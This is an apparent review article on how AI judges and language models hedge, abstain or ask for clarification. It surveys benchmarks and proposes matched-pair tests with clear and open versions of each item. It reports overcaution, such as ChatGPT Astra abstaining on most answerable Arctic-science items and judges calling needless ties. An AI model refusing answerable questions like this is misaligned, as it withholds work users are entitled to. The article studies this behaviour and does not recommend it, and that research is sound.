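The judges could still find the better answer. In a two-step procedure, the judge rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, then compared the records without seeing the citations. All three commercial judges then chose the better answer in at least 97% of the moderate pairs. The first step does some of the judging, since it notes what is missing, and the procedure cost more than five times as much as a single call. But it removed the false ties without bringing back the preference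 for citations.

### Middle scores

Central tendency bias is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, and researchers have long studied it in people. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four language models scoring the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues selected 597 drawings that people had already scored, with 100 at each level except 0, which had 97. The models then scored them using a written description of each level.

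GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. This was not obvious from its overall results, because it came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as an image-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted scores towards the middle even more. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

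Every drawing had a human score, so all the items were clear, if the scores can be trusted. GPT-5 was still far from blanket hedging. It was wrong by 0.67 points on average, while a judge that gave every drawing a 3 would be wrong by 1.5. Some errors towards the middle are also unavoidable, since no score can go above 5 or below 0. But the trained network faced the same limits, and its rate of errors towards the middle was 25.6%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

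Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognise extreme cases but tended not to give them extreme scores. Their evidence supports this better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1, so it distinguished the two levels but set a high bar for the lowest score. At the top, they point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, which shows that it would use the highest score. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one. A cautious judge that could tell the two levels apart should have given more 5s to the better drawings, so these numbers suggest that GPT-5 couldn't distinguish them.

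Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-5. In one, they showed it 30 scored examples, five for each level. The share of 5s it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. In the other, they removed the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious. The share of 5s scored correctly fell to 5%, while the share of 0s was almost unchanged at 37%. They suggest that training on human preferences may have passed on people's dislike of extreme ratings, but they did not test this.

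Scores that bunch together can still put items in a useful order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of academic papers were mostly 6s and 7s, and direct comparison was better at picking out papers that later attracted citations. In the 2026 paper's own tests against human scores, direct comparison lost its advantage once each method used a cut-off suited to its own scores. The ratings had been in the wrong place on the scale, but they ordered the papers about as well as direct comparison did. Scores that are exactly equal, as in most of GPT-5's ties, can't order items at all.

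### Declining to judge

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges that score answers to questions about images. It altered 1,804 items in nine ways and checked how the scores changed. Some alterations removed the question, the image or both. Others substituted an unrelated question or image, and the rest made harmless changes, such as adjusting the image's appearance. A good judge should lower its score when something essential is missing or mismatched, and keep it steady after a harmless change.

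In the main test, judges had to give a number every time. Lee and colleagues then let three judges answer "N/A" if they could not assess an item. The table shows how often each judge did so.

| Change to the item | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Both removed | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
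| Unrelated question | 0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmless changes (average) | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These judges did not hedge indiscriminately. If items with something removed count as open and items with harmless changes count as clear, discrimination is 0.49 for GPT-5 mini, 0.54 for Qwen3-VL and 0.09 for LLaVA-Critic, which scored low because it hedged too little. The mismatched items are harder to classify. They should get a low score under the benchmark's design, so Qwen3-VL's frequent N/As would be false hedges, but the prompt allowed N/A for anything "nonsensical".

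Judges handled missing evidence very differently when they could answer N/A. When both the question and the image were missing and GPT-5 mini had to give a number, it lowered its score by only about a third of the possible amount. With N/A available, it declined to score 87% of the same items. Much of the apparent false decisiveness therefore came from requiring a number.

Lee and colleagues exclude N/A answers from the reliability score and report their frequency separately. A judge could therefore answer N/A to difficult items with harmless changes without lowering its score. A justified N/A also earns no credit. When Qwen3-VL was allowed to decline, its score on items with both parts removed fell from 0.41 to 0.12, because the score covered only the 4.4% of items on which it failed to decline. If each N/A on these items counted as correct, the score would be about 0.96.

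*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that Jev Choice, a judge it distinguishes from ordinary language models, abstained on only 28 of 3,414 items. Seventeen of these asked how well a chatbot had recovered from an error in a conversation, a question that human raters could also answer N/A. Jev Choice assigned more probability to N/A for conversations where human raters had chosen it more often (a rank correlation of 0.62 across 25 conversations). Other abstentions involved replies with almost nothing to check, such as "You're welcome!" The language-model judges also abstained mainly on the error-recovery question. Abstention seems to have been rare here because few test items called for it.

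### Models that rarely hedge on moral choices

Models have shown much less indecision than people in contested moral cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in June 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked models which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. In one experiment, the options were patient A, patient B or a coin flip. People often chose the coin flip, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but far less than people.

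To check whether the models rarely chose the option because of its wording, Dickerson and colleagues tried four replacements: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose any of these, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Similarly, the older judges in the No-Consensus Benchmark seldom called ties when comparing two sides of a disputed question. Newer models may behave differently.

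The study included clear cases, in which one patient was the better choice in every respect. More than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and the models generally did too. But these cases came from a separate experiment without the coin option, so they can't show how often people or models hedge when the answer is clear.

The human rate isn't an ideal target either. People's coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the scenarios, rather than concentrated in those where several attributes conflicted. One possible reason is that some people chose the coin on principle. Someone who thinks age should not affect who gets a kidney may regard a coin flip as the fair way to choose between an older and a younger patient. For that person, choosing the coin is a decision about how to allocate the kidney rather than a sign of indecision.

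Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None had used the coin before training, and all of them used it afterwards, but often in different cases from the people. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Individual choices like these may be hard to predict, since a small neural network trained only on this data predicted 66.6% of the decisions, about the same as the best language model's 65.8%. Still, anyone who looked only at how often the trained models hedged would have overestimated how closely their indecision matched people's.

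### What the hedging rate depends on

The next table compares the main results. Yu and colleagues' figure counts contradictions, and the best-of-N figures for direct comparison cover only pairs that had tied when scored separately.

| Study and condition | Hedging on clear items | Hedging on open items |
|---|---|---|
| *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*: separate scores | at least 60% | not reported |
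| The same study: direct comparison | 2% | under 40% |
| Yu and colleagues: two orders | 24–45% | not tested |
| Tapwal and colleagues: Proof-Before-Preference | unknown | 82–94% |
| Zhao and colleagues: Claude, level 3 | 28.5% | 96–100% |
| Zhao and colleagues: GPT-5.5, level 4 | about 98% | not reported |
| Lee and colleagues: GPT-5 mini, N/A allowed | 0% | 49% |
| Dickerson and colleagues: coin flip | not tested | rare for most models |

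None of these studies shows a judge that hedges on everything under an ordinary prompt. Where rates are available for both open and clear-cut items, the judges hedge more on the open ones, sometimes much more. The highest false-hedge rates come from conditions that make ties very likely, either by scoring answers separately on a coarse scale or by telling the judge to ignore most of the differences between them.

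Format and prompt can change how often a judge hedges more than the choice of model does. GPT-5 went from tying 60% of pairs to tying 4% when it saw both answers together, and GPT-5.5 went from tying none of the moderate pairs to tying almost all of them as the prompt became stricter. Models also differ under identical conditions, with an N/A rate of 87% for GPT-5 mini and 20% for LLaVA-Critic, but a ranking of models under one prompt may not hold under another. Zhao and colleagues single out Claude and DeepSeek for excess ties at level 3, but GPT-5.5 tied the most at level 4.

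The temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, can also affect how often a judge abstains. When *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) lowered it from 1 to 0 for a judge based on Qwen, abstentions rose by 14.7 percentage points and wrong decisions fell by 12.8, so correct decisions fell by about 2 points. By these estimates, the change is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 0.87 times as bad as a wrong decision, but the paper's statistical bounds guarantee a benefit only if it is less than 0.165 times as bad.

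## Whether language models call clear questions ambiguous

Research on ambiguous questions often reports results for clear ones too, for comparison. How often models call clear questions ambiguous depends heavily on the task. When told to look for ambiguity, ten older models reported it, on average, in about half of the clear questions, but they almost never mentioned it when they simply had to answer.

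### When the task is to find ambiguity

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a collection that marks which questions have more than one reading. Of these, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were not. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The collection also includes about four rewrites of each ambiguous question, each with only one reading.

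Su and Cardie tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models. The paper mostly calls the Claude models version 3.5, but one of its tables lists identifiers for version 4.5. Newer models have superseded all ten. In one task, the model labelled each question ambiguous or unambiguous, explained the label and listed any alternative readings. In the other task, the model answered the question, and a separate model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether the response asked for clarification.

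If the label "ambiguous" counts as a hedge, the paper's figures give a discrimination score for each model. All percentages in the table are for questions without supporting passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Discrimination | Sought clarification when answering (ambiguous / clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.24 | 2.3% / 0.2% |
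| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.24 | 0.3% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.20 | 0.7% / 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.18 | 0.5% / 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.11 | 0.5% / 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.09 | 0.5% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.07 | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.05 | 0.2% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.05 | 0.3% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.02 | 1.9% / 2.8% |

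Eight of the ten models labelled at least 60% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but all eight did worse on the clear ones, so a test without clear questions would have made them look better than they were. Qwen2.5 14B hedged indiscriminately, calling about 70% of both the ambiguous and the clear questions ambiguous. The three lowest discrimination scores are too close to zero, given the number of questions, to show that those models could tell the two kinds apart. Six of the ten models had lower overall accuracy than a program that always answered "ambiguous", which would have scored 57.5%.

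GPT-4 had the opposite bias from GPT-4o. It tended to call questions clear, and it missed 85% of the ambiguous ones. Yet the two models were about equally good at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, with a signal detection sensitivity (d′) of 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. They differed in their threshold for calling a question ambiguous. The criterion (c), which is higher when a model calls fewer questions ambiguous at a given sensitivity, was 1.30 for GPT-4 and −0.58 for GPT-4o.

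Some of the 425 clear questions may have a second reading that the annotators missed, which would make the false-hedge rates too high. Missed readings probably explain only a small part of those rates, because every model except GPT-4 also called between 37% and 65% of the rewrites ambiguous, even though each rewrite was meant to have a single reading.

Su and Cardie repeated the task with the Wikipedia passages that AmbigQA supplies for each question. They argue that the passages mainly acted as a cue that a question was answerable, because several models became less likely to call anything ambiguous. But when the original clear questions are used as the comparison, discrimination rose for nine of the ten models, from an average of 0.12 to 0.21, so the passages did more than change how readily the models called questions ambiguous.

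The rewrites support their suspicion better. With the rewrites as the clear items, average discrimination fell from 0.15 to 0.07 when the passages were added. Claude Sonnet, for instance, called 37% of the rewrites ambiguous without passages and 47% with them. One possible reason is that passages about *Annie* mention all three versions, even when the question already names one. A model that notices several versions in the passages but does not check whether the question specifies one would wrongly call the question ambiguous.

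The models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous also differed somewhat from people's. Su and Cardie used GPT-5 to sort the explanations for ambiguous questions that each model had labelled correctly. The models' explanations more often cited a name shared by several people or things, and less often cited unclear scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War referred to a continent, a front or a single battle.

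### When the task is to answer

The models rarely showed this sensitivity to ambiguity in their ordinary answers, as the last column of the table shows. No model asked for clarification on more than 5.4% of either kind of question. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5 14B, which asked most often on clear questions, asked slightly less often on ambiguous ones.

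These rates are small enough for labeling errors by GPT-5 nano to matter. According to GPT-5 nano's labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the clear questions and never refused or asked for clarification. About 99.5% of its responses should therefore have been pure answers, but GPT-5 nano put only 93.4% in that category. The study also has no separate category for a response that names the actress in each version of *Annie*, so such a response would count simply as an answer. Some models may therefore have acknowledged ambiguity in a way the study did not record.

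Su and Cardie describe the gap as models knowing that a question is ambiguous without showing it. That description fits GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet better than Qwen2.5 14B, which labeled clear questions ambiguous as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its correct labels are little evidence of knowledge.

Part of the gap probably comes from the instructions. The classification prompt describes the model as an expert at analysing ambiguity and defines a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, periods or contexts. Almost any short factual question could meet that definition if the model looked hard enough. A request for an answer does not prompt the model to look for other readings, and the most likely reading is often a reasonable guess. The model can therefore classify a question as ambiguous but answer the same question without treating it as ambiguous.

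Training may widen the gap. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to answer directly because human raters reward such answers, though they did not test this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) offers some support from training a model to ask for clarification. When trained without a bonus for deciding correctly when to ask, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries. A version trained with neither that bonus nor a second reward for useful questions asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones.

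Asking an evaluator whether an item is ambiguous doesn't measure how it handles ambiguity when giving verdicts. The evaluator may spot ambiguity because the question has lowered its threshold, then ignore the same ambiguity when it has to pick a winner. Telling it to check for ambiguity before judging might also lead it to treat clear items as ambiguous in its verdicts, as it does when classifying them, so testers need to include that instruction with clear items as well as ambiguous ones.

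### Abstention on unanswerable questions

If models generally hedged, they should also decline to answer many questions that they could answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this in *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 datasets and 20 models. The datasets include answerable questions as well as questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated.

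The main measure was recall, the equivalent of the correct-hedge rate. Average recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, so even the best model answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have left open. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 1 on most datasets. They conclude that the models rarely abstained too much.

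Precision measures this less directly than the false-hedge rate does, because it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. But several of the datasets pair each complete question with a copy that lacks the necessary context, so a model that always abstained would have a precision of only 0.5 on them. On such a dataset, a model with a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.95 would wrongly abstain on about 3.5% of the answerable questions.

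This result is more convincing because abstentions included caveats and statements of uncertainty as well as refusals, so a model that hedged every answer should have had low precision. However, the scoring method may have inflated both precision and recall. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and its prompt included the label saying whether the question called for one. The prompt included a warning that the label could be wrong, but the label may still have biased the model toward agreeing with it. The model's judgments matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample.

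The study is good evidence that language models in 2025 did not generally abstain on everything, though newer models have since replaced all those it tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding a system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision, so at least some models could become more cautious without hedging on everything.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, repeated Su and Cardie's pattern within a single response. DeepSeek R1 Distill had an average recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the Llama model it was built on, and s1.1 had 0.43, compared with 0.71 for its Qwen base. Their working often contained doubts that their final answers left out. Scoring the working as well raised recall but lowered precision, which means the working also contained doubts about questions the models could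 answer.

### Hedging words and wrong answers

A model can also give a definite answer in cautious language, with words such as "I think" or "might". Readers may take these words as a warning that the answer could be wrong, even though the model has not withheld a verdict. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much warning such words give.

The study took 142 factual questions and made a second version of each by removing the person or thing it was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026, five models with openly available weights answered both versions: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b, the 31B version of Gemma 4 and the 27B version of Gemma 3. They were newer than most of the models in the other two studies but did not include any leading proprietary models.

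The models used hedging words in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers with hedging words were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without them. Hedging was therefore some evidence of error, but three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedging words.

Sadi and colleagues summarise the relation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that wrong answers always sound less certain, and 0.5 means that the wording gives no help. For a simple yes-or-no signal, AUROC equals half of one plus the difference between the two rates:

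AUROC = ½ × (1 + 0.247 − 0.111) ≈ 0.57

The published value is 0.56 because the raters used three levels of certainty instead of two. A reader who tried to tell a wrong answer from a right one by how sure the wording sounded, and guessed when both sounded equally sure, would succeed about 56% of the time.

Hedging words appeared in 27.3% of the models' wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They appeared in 16.4% of right answers to incomplete questions and 8.2% of right answers to complete ones. Across all answers, the rate works out to about 22% for incomplete questions and 14% for complete ones. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it.

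The raters agreed only moderately when they first coded these words, then reread the definitions and scored them again. The middle level covered both plain statements and weaker qualifications such as "likely", so some answers counted as unhedged still contained mild qualifications.

Asking for clarification was a much better sign that a question was incomplete than cautious wording was. The models asked for clarification or refused to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and 1.7% of the complete ones, for a discrimination of 0.32. Most of the 12 abstentions on complete questions came from items that referred to a list of options the models could not see. Sadi and colleagues obtained these results only because they checked their scoring and relabeled 247 replies. Both raters had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers.

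### Gaps that a model can see

The five models asked for clarification far more often than Su and Cardie's ten did. Newer training may explain some of this, but the questions also differed. The phrase "this chief" shows that something is missing, but a model can notice that "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous only if it knows there are several versions of Annie.

Thakur and colleagues found a similar contrast with their Minecraft questions, where documents let both models check whether the answer was there. Without documents, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 43% of the unanswerable questions and 24% of the answerable ones. After one search of the wiki, it declined 70% and 2%. Gemini 3 Flash rarely declined any question without documents, but with them it declined 71% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones.

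Uncertainty about an answer is a poor substitute for such evidence, because a model can also be uncertain when it hasn't learned the answer. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) adds that a model that has learned only one of the possible answers will keep giving it, which makes an ambiguous question look clear.

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tested groups of fairly small models, some of which they had trained on AmbigQA, on 1,971 AmbigQA questions. Total uncertainty about the answer separated ambiguous questions from clear ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. The AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.76, on reading-comprehension questions where the researchers had deleted the relevant sentences from half of the passages.

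The models' knowledge may account for much of the difference. They answered 87% to 92% of the reading questions correctly when the passage was complete, so uncertainty usually meant the passage was missing something. On the clear AmbigQA questions, they were right only 23% to 36% of the time, so they had reason to be uncertain about nearly everything.

Vashurin and colleagues did better by separating the two sources of uncertainty. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write five clarified versions of each question, and measured how much the answers changed between versions. This part of the uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67 on AmbigQA, which is still a weak signal for deciding whether to hedge on a single question.

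### Tests of recent models

Tests from late 2026 are mostly of assistants and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and in many of these tests the models still hedge too little. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 1.6% of one set of vague requests and 2.0% of another when its prompt did not encourage it to ask. Two human annotators thought a question was necessary for at least 96% of the requests they checked. The annotators could see the complete request beside the vague one, which must have made it easier to notice what was missing, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between their judgments and the model's behavior.

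*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 48 tasks to five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each task had a complete version and six versions with ambiguous or missing information. The models asked for clarification most often when the goal was missing (32% of runs) and least often when the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files (5%). An omitted restriction is harder to notice than a missing goal because the task may contain no sign that a rule was left out.

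The paper gives a partial comparison with complete tasks, for one combination of model and software. GLM-5.3, running in a program called Codex, was selective: it stopped to ask and left the task unfinished in 39% of runs with a missing goal, but in only 0.7% of runs with full instructions. The surrounding software also made a large difference, as DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs with incomplete tasks in one program and 3% in another.

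Models also differ in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates alone don't show which model asked selectively. GPT-5.2 completed fewer of its tasks than Claude did.

Recent models sometimes question things that are already clear. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists several forms of this, including asking about details the user has specified and asking for confirmation after the model has understood correctly.

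The strongest sign of near-blanket hedging in a recent model comes from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which some items have no valid answer. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the items with a valid answer and on 68.6% of all items. If the two kinds of item were equally common, as the paper's calculation of chance performance assumes, it abstained on about 74% of the items without a valid answer, and its discrimination (the difference between its abstention rates on the two kinds) was only about 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, abstained on just 1.1% of all items, so OpenAI's models do not all hedge this way.

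Astra may have abstained on some questions because it lacked specialised knowledge, although it had the highest accuracy of the eight models tested. It also had the highest F1 score for abstention, but its 0.618 was below the 0.67 that a blanket hedger gets on an evenly divided test.

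## Building tests that pair clear items with open ones

A set of ambiguous questions usually also differs from a set of clear ones in topic, length and difficulty, and any of these differences could explain why an evaluator hedges more on one set. Matched pairs, like the two versions of the remark about William, rule out most of these explanations because the two items in each pair differ so little.

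### One case in several versions

The easiest starting point is an open item with an obvious gap, such as "Ruth had promised to drive Omar to the airport. An hour before they were due to leave, she cancelled because something had come up at home. Was it wrong of her to cancel?" The verdict depends on the missing fact, which is what came up at home.

The tester makes a clear version by supplying the missing fact. In one version, Ruth's son had collapsed, so she did nothing wrong. Another version, in which she stayed at home to watch a film, reverses the verdict. The table also includes two rewordings, which should leave the response unchanged.

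| Version | Ruth cancelled because... | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | something had come up at home | Hedge |
| Emergency | her son had collapsed at home | Not wrong |
| Film | a good film had come on at home | Wrong |
| Vague, reworded | something had happened at home | Hedge |
| Emergency, reworded | her daughter had collapsed at home | Not wrong |

The film version is there to catch an evaluator that hedges when Ruth's reason is vague and excuses her whenever it is specific. Such an evaluator would get the vague and emergency versions right without weighing her reason. The two clear versions also give some evidence that the vague one is open, since they show that ordinary facts can push the verdict either way. This evidence is weak, because a strange enough fact can reverse almost any verdict.

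The evaluator shouldn't know which version it has. Every version should come with the same instructions and the same permission to hedge, in a new conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested what happens when questions share a conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, with each question asked either alone or after 5 to 50 others that had mostly received the same answer. The earlier answers moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model had wavered when asked alone, so a shared conversation would probably distort answers to open items most. A history balanced between "yes" and "no" also pushed the models towards "no".

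People then check the labels without knowing what the tester intended. Each person should see only one version of a case, because someone who has just read about the collapsed son will much more easily notice what the vague version leaves out.

### Scoring the pair

An evaluator earns credit for Ruth's case only if it hedges on the vague version and gives the right verdict on the clear ones. An evaluator that always hedges or never hedges therefore scores zero. One that hedges at random on a share *p* of items, and otherwise picks a verdict by coin flip, passes a pair of one vague and one clear version with probability *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is at most 12.5%. If it must pass the vague, emergency and film versions together, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *p*)²/4, which is at most 3.7%.

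Pair scoring has a simple relation to discrimination, J, if one ignores for a moment whether the verdicts on clear items are right. An evaluator can hedge on both items of a pair, on neither, on the open one only (a pass) or on the clear one only (a reversal). The correct-hedge rate counts the passes and the pairs with two hedges. The false-hedge rate counts the reversals and the pairs with two hedges. Subtracting one from the other gives

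J = share of pairs passed − share of pairs reversed

The pass rate can therefore make an evaluator look better than it is. An evaluator that decides whether to hedge by coin flip passes 25% of pairs, but it also reverses 25%, and its J is 0. Testers who report pair scores should also report reversals.

### What earlier tests contribute

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, presents its questions in two kinds of context. An ambiguous context mentions two people from different social groups but doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. A disambiguated context adds the missing fact. A model that answers from a stereotype when the fact is missing fails on the ambiguous contexts, and one that always answers "unknown" fails on the disambiguated ones.

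Merging the two results removes that protection. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, used BBQ to test a method for getting models to abstain. For each of four models, they report one accuracy figure for the whole set, between 60% and 70% with their method. This figure doesn't show how many of the errors were unnecessary abstentions. Their measure also counts an abstention as correct when the model would have answered wrongly, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

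*AMBICOREF* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) pairs ambiguous sentences with clear ones that differ only slightly. In "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", the word "she" could refer to Abby or Brittney. Changing "upset" to "hugged" makes "she" refer to Abby. The researchers generated more than 96,000 sentences from templates like this one, then asked crowd workers to interpret a sample. On the clear sentences, the workers chose the intended person 83% to 92% of the time for three of the four kinds of template, but only 68% of the time for the fourth, which included sentences such as "Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one". On the ambiguous sentences, most workers were unsure or said that the pronoun was ambiguous.

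Yuan and colleagues tested five older programs that link pronouns to names, leaving out any template on which a program got fewer than 40% of the clear sentences right. Four of the five gave almost the same output for the clear and ambiguous versions. Human readers did notice the difference, so the fault probably lay with the programs and not the sentences.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, built 200 pairs of trivia questions by removing a name or a detail from clear questions. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" When a model asked for clarification, another model that could see the full question played the user and supplied it. Needless questions carried no penalty at first, and a system that always asked got 53.5% of the final answers right, almost level with the 54.75% for a system that tried to ask only when necessary.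 When Kuhn and colleagues took away a fifth of the credit for right answers that followed a needless question, the scores fell to 48.25 and 54.40. Even with that penalty, the system that always asked did much better than their default model, which almost never asked and scored 34.25.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses 680 high-ambiguity moral scenarios and 687 low-ambiguity ones, without matching them by subject. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In a high-ambiguity one, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. The two groups also differ in the options they offer. Each low-ambiguity scenario has one good option and one that breaks a moral rule, while both options in a high-ambiguity scenario may be bad. Because the groups are not matched, a model could tell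 them apart by checking for an obviously decent option, without finding any of the dilemmas difficult.

The survey tested 28 models and discouraged refusals, so it measured uncertainty by how much a model's choices varied when a question was repeated in different wording. Most models were consistent on the low-ambiguity scenarios and varied on the others. But this measure doesn't show whether a model recognised that a question was open. Some small models also varied on the low-ambiguity scenarios, because their answers changed with the question's format or the order of the options. Several of the most capable models, including GPT-4, had firm preferences on most of the dilemmas, and because they had no way to hedge, their answers couldn't show whether they also saw the other side.

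AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, applies pair scoring most strictly. Each of its 263 pairs contains two versions of a task for an AI agent in a simulated software environment, such as changing a booking or sending a payment. The agent can go ahead with one version, while the other has a single change to the request, the environment or the tools that gives it a reason to stop. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Abstaining requires an explicit refusal or a question, and expressing doubts after making the payment does not count.

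The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but for a different reason:

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The pair score alone would hide that Gemini tended to go ahead and Opus to hold back, so it needs the two separate rates beside it. In each row, the pair score is close to the product of those rates, so success on one version of a task barely predicted success on the other. An agent could be competent at a task and still not notice when it should stop.

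Language models wrote these pairs, so some labels may be wrong. Liu and colleagues had a model from a different family search for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should abstain. Three people then checked 100 of the pairs, and each judged at least 94 well designed. People who test evaluators could also search for counterexamples. Before accepting the vague version of Ruth's case as open, they could ask another model for the best argument that only one verdict is defensible.

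### Cues that give the answer away

Matched versions still differ in one way, and that difference may follow a recognisable pattern. Many of Kuhn and colleagues' ambiguous questions contain a pronoun with no referent, so an evaluator could learn to hedge whenever it finds a "she" that refers to nobody. If a tester wrote 200 cases like Ruth's and used "something had come up" in every open version, the evaluator could pass by hedging whenever the word "something" appeared.

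Look-alike items are a good defence. Here the tester could write "something had come up at home: her son had collapsed", which contains the vague phrase but has a clear verdict. The tester could also write "Her sister had called from home", which is specific but leaves the verdict open.

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) systematically made look-alikes from 40 ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person might have the telescope. Changing "telescope" to "binoculars" keeps both readings, while changing it to "book" leaves only one sensible reading, because a book isn't used for seeing things. They also tried words that rhyme, such as "gyroscope". The full set has 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous.

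In the study, four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged whether each sentence was ambiguous. Gemma answered yes to nearly everything. Its accuracy was the highest of the four, 53%, on the part of the set where about half the sentences were ambiguous, but only 25% to 27% on the parts where most were clear. For most of the models, errors were most common on sentences where a substitution had removed the ambiguity. When asked to explain the two readings of a sentence in which a synonym had replaced a word, some models explained the original telescope sentence instead. That sentence is a standard textbook example and was probably in their training data, so testers should prefer new cases to famous ones.

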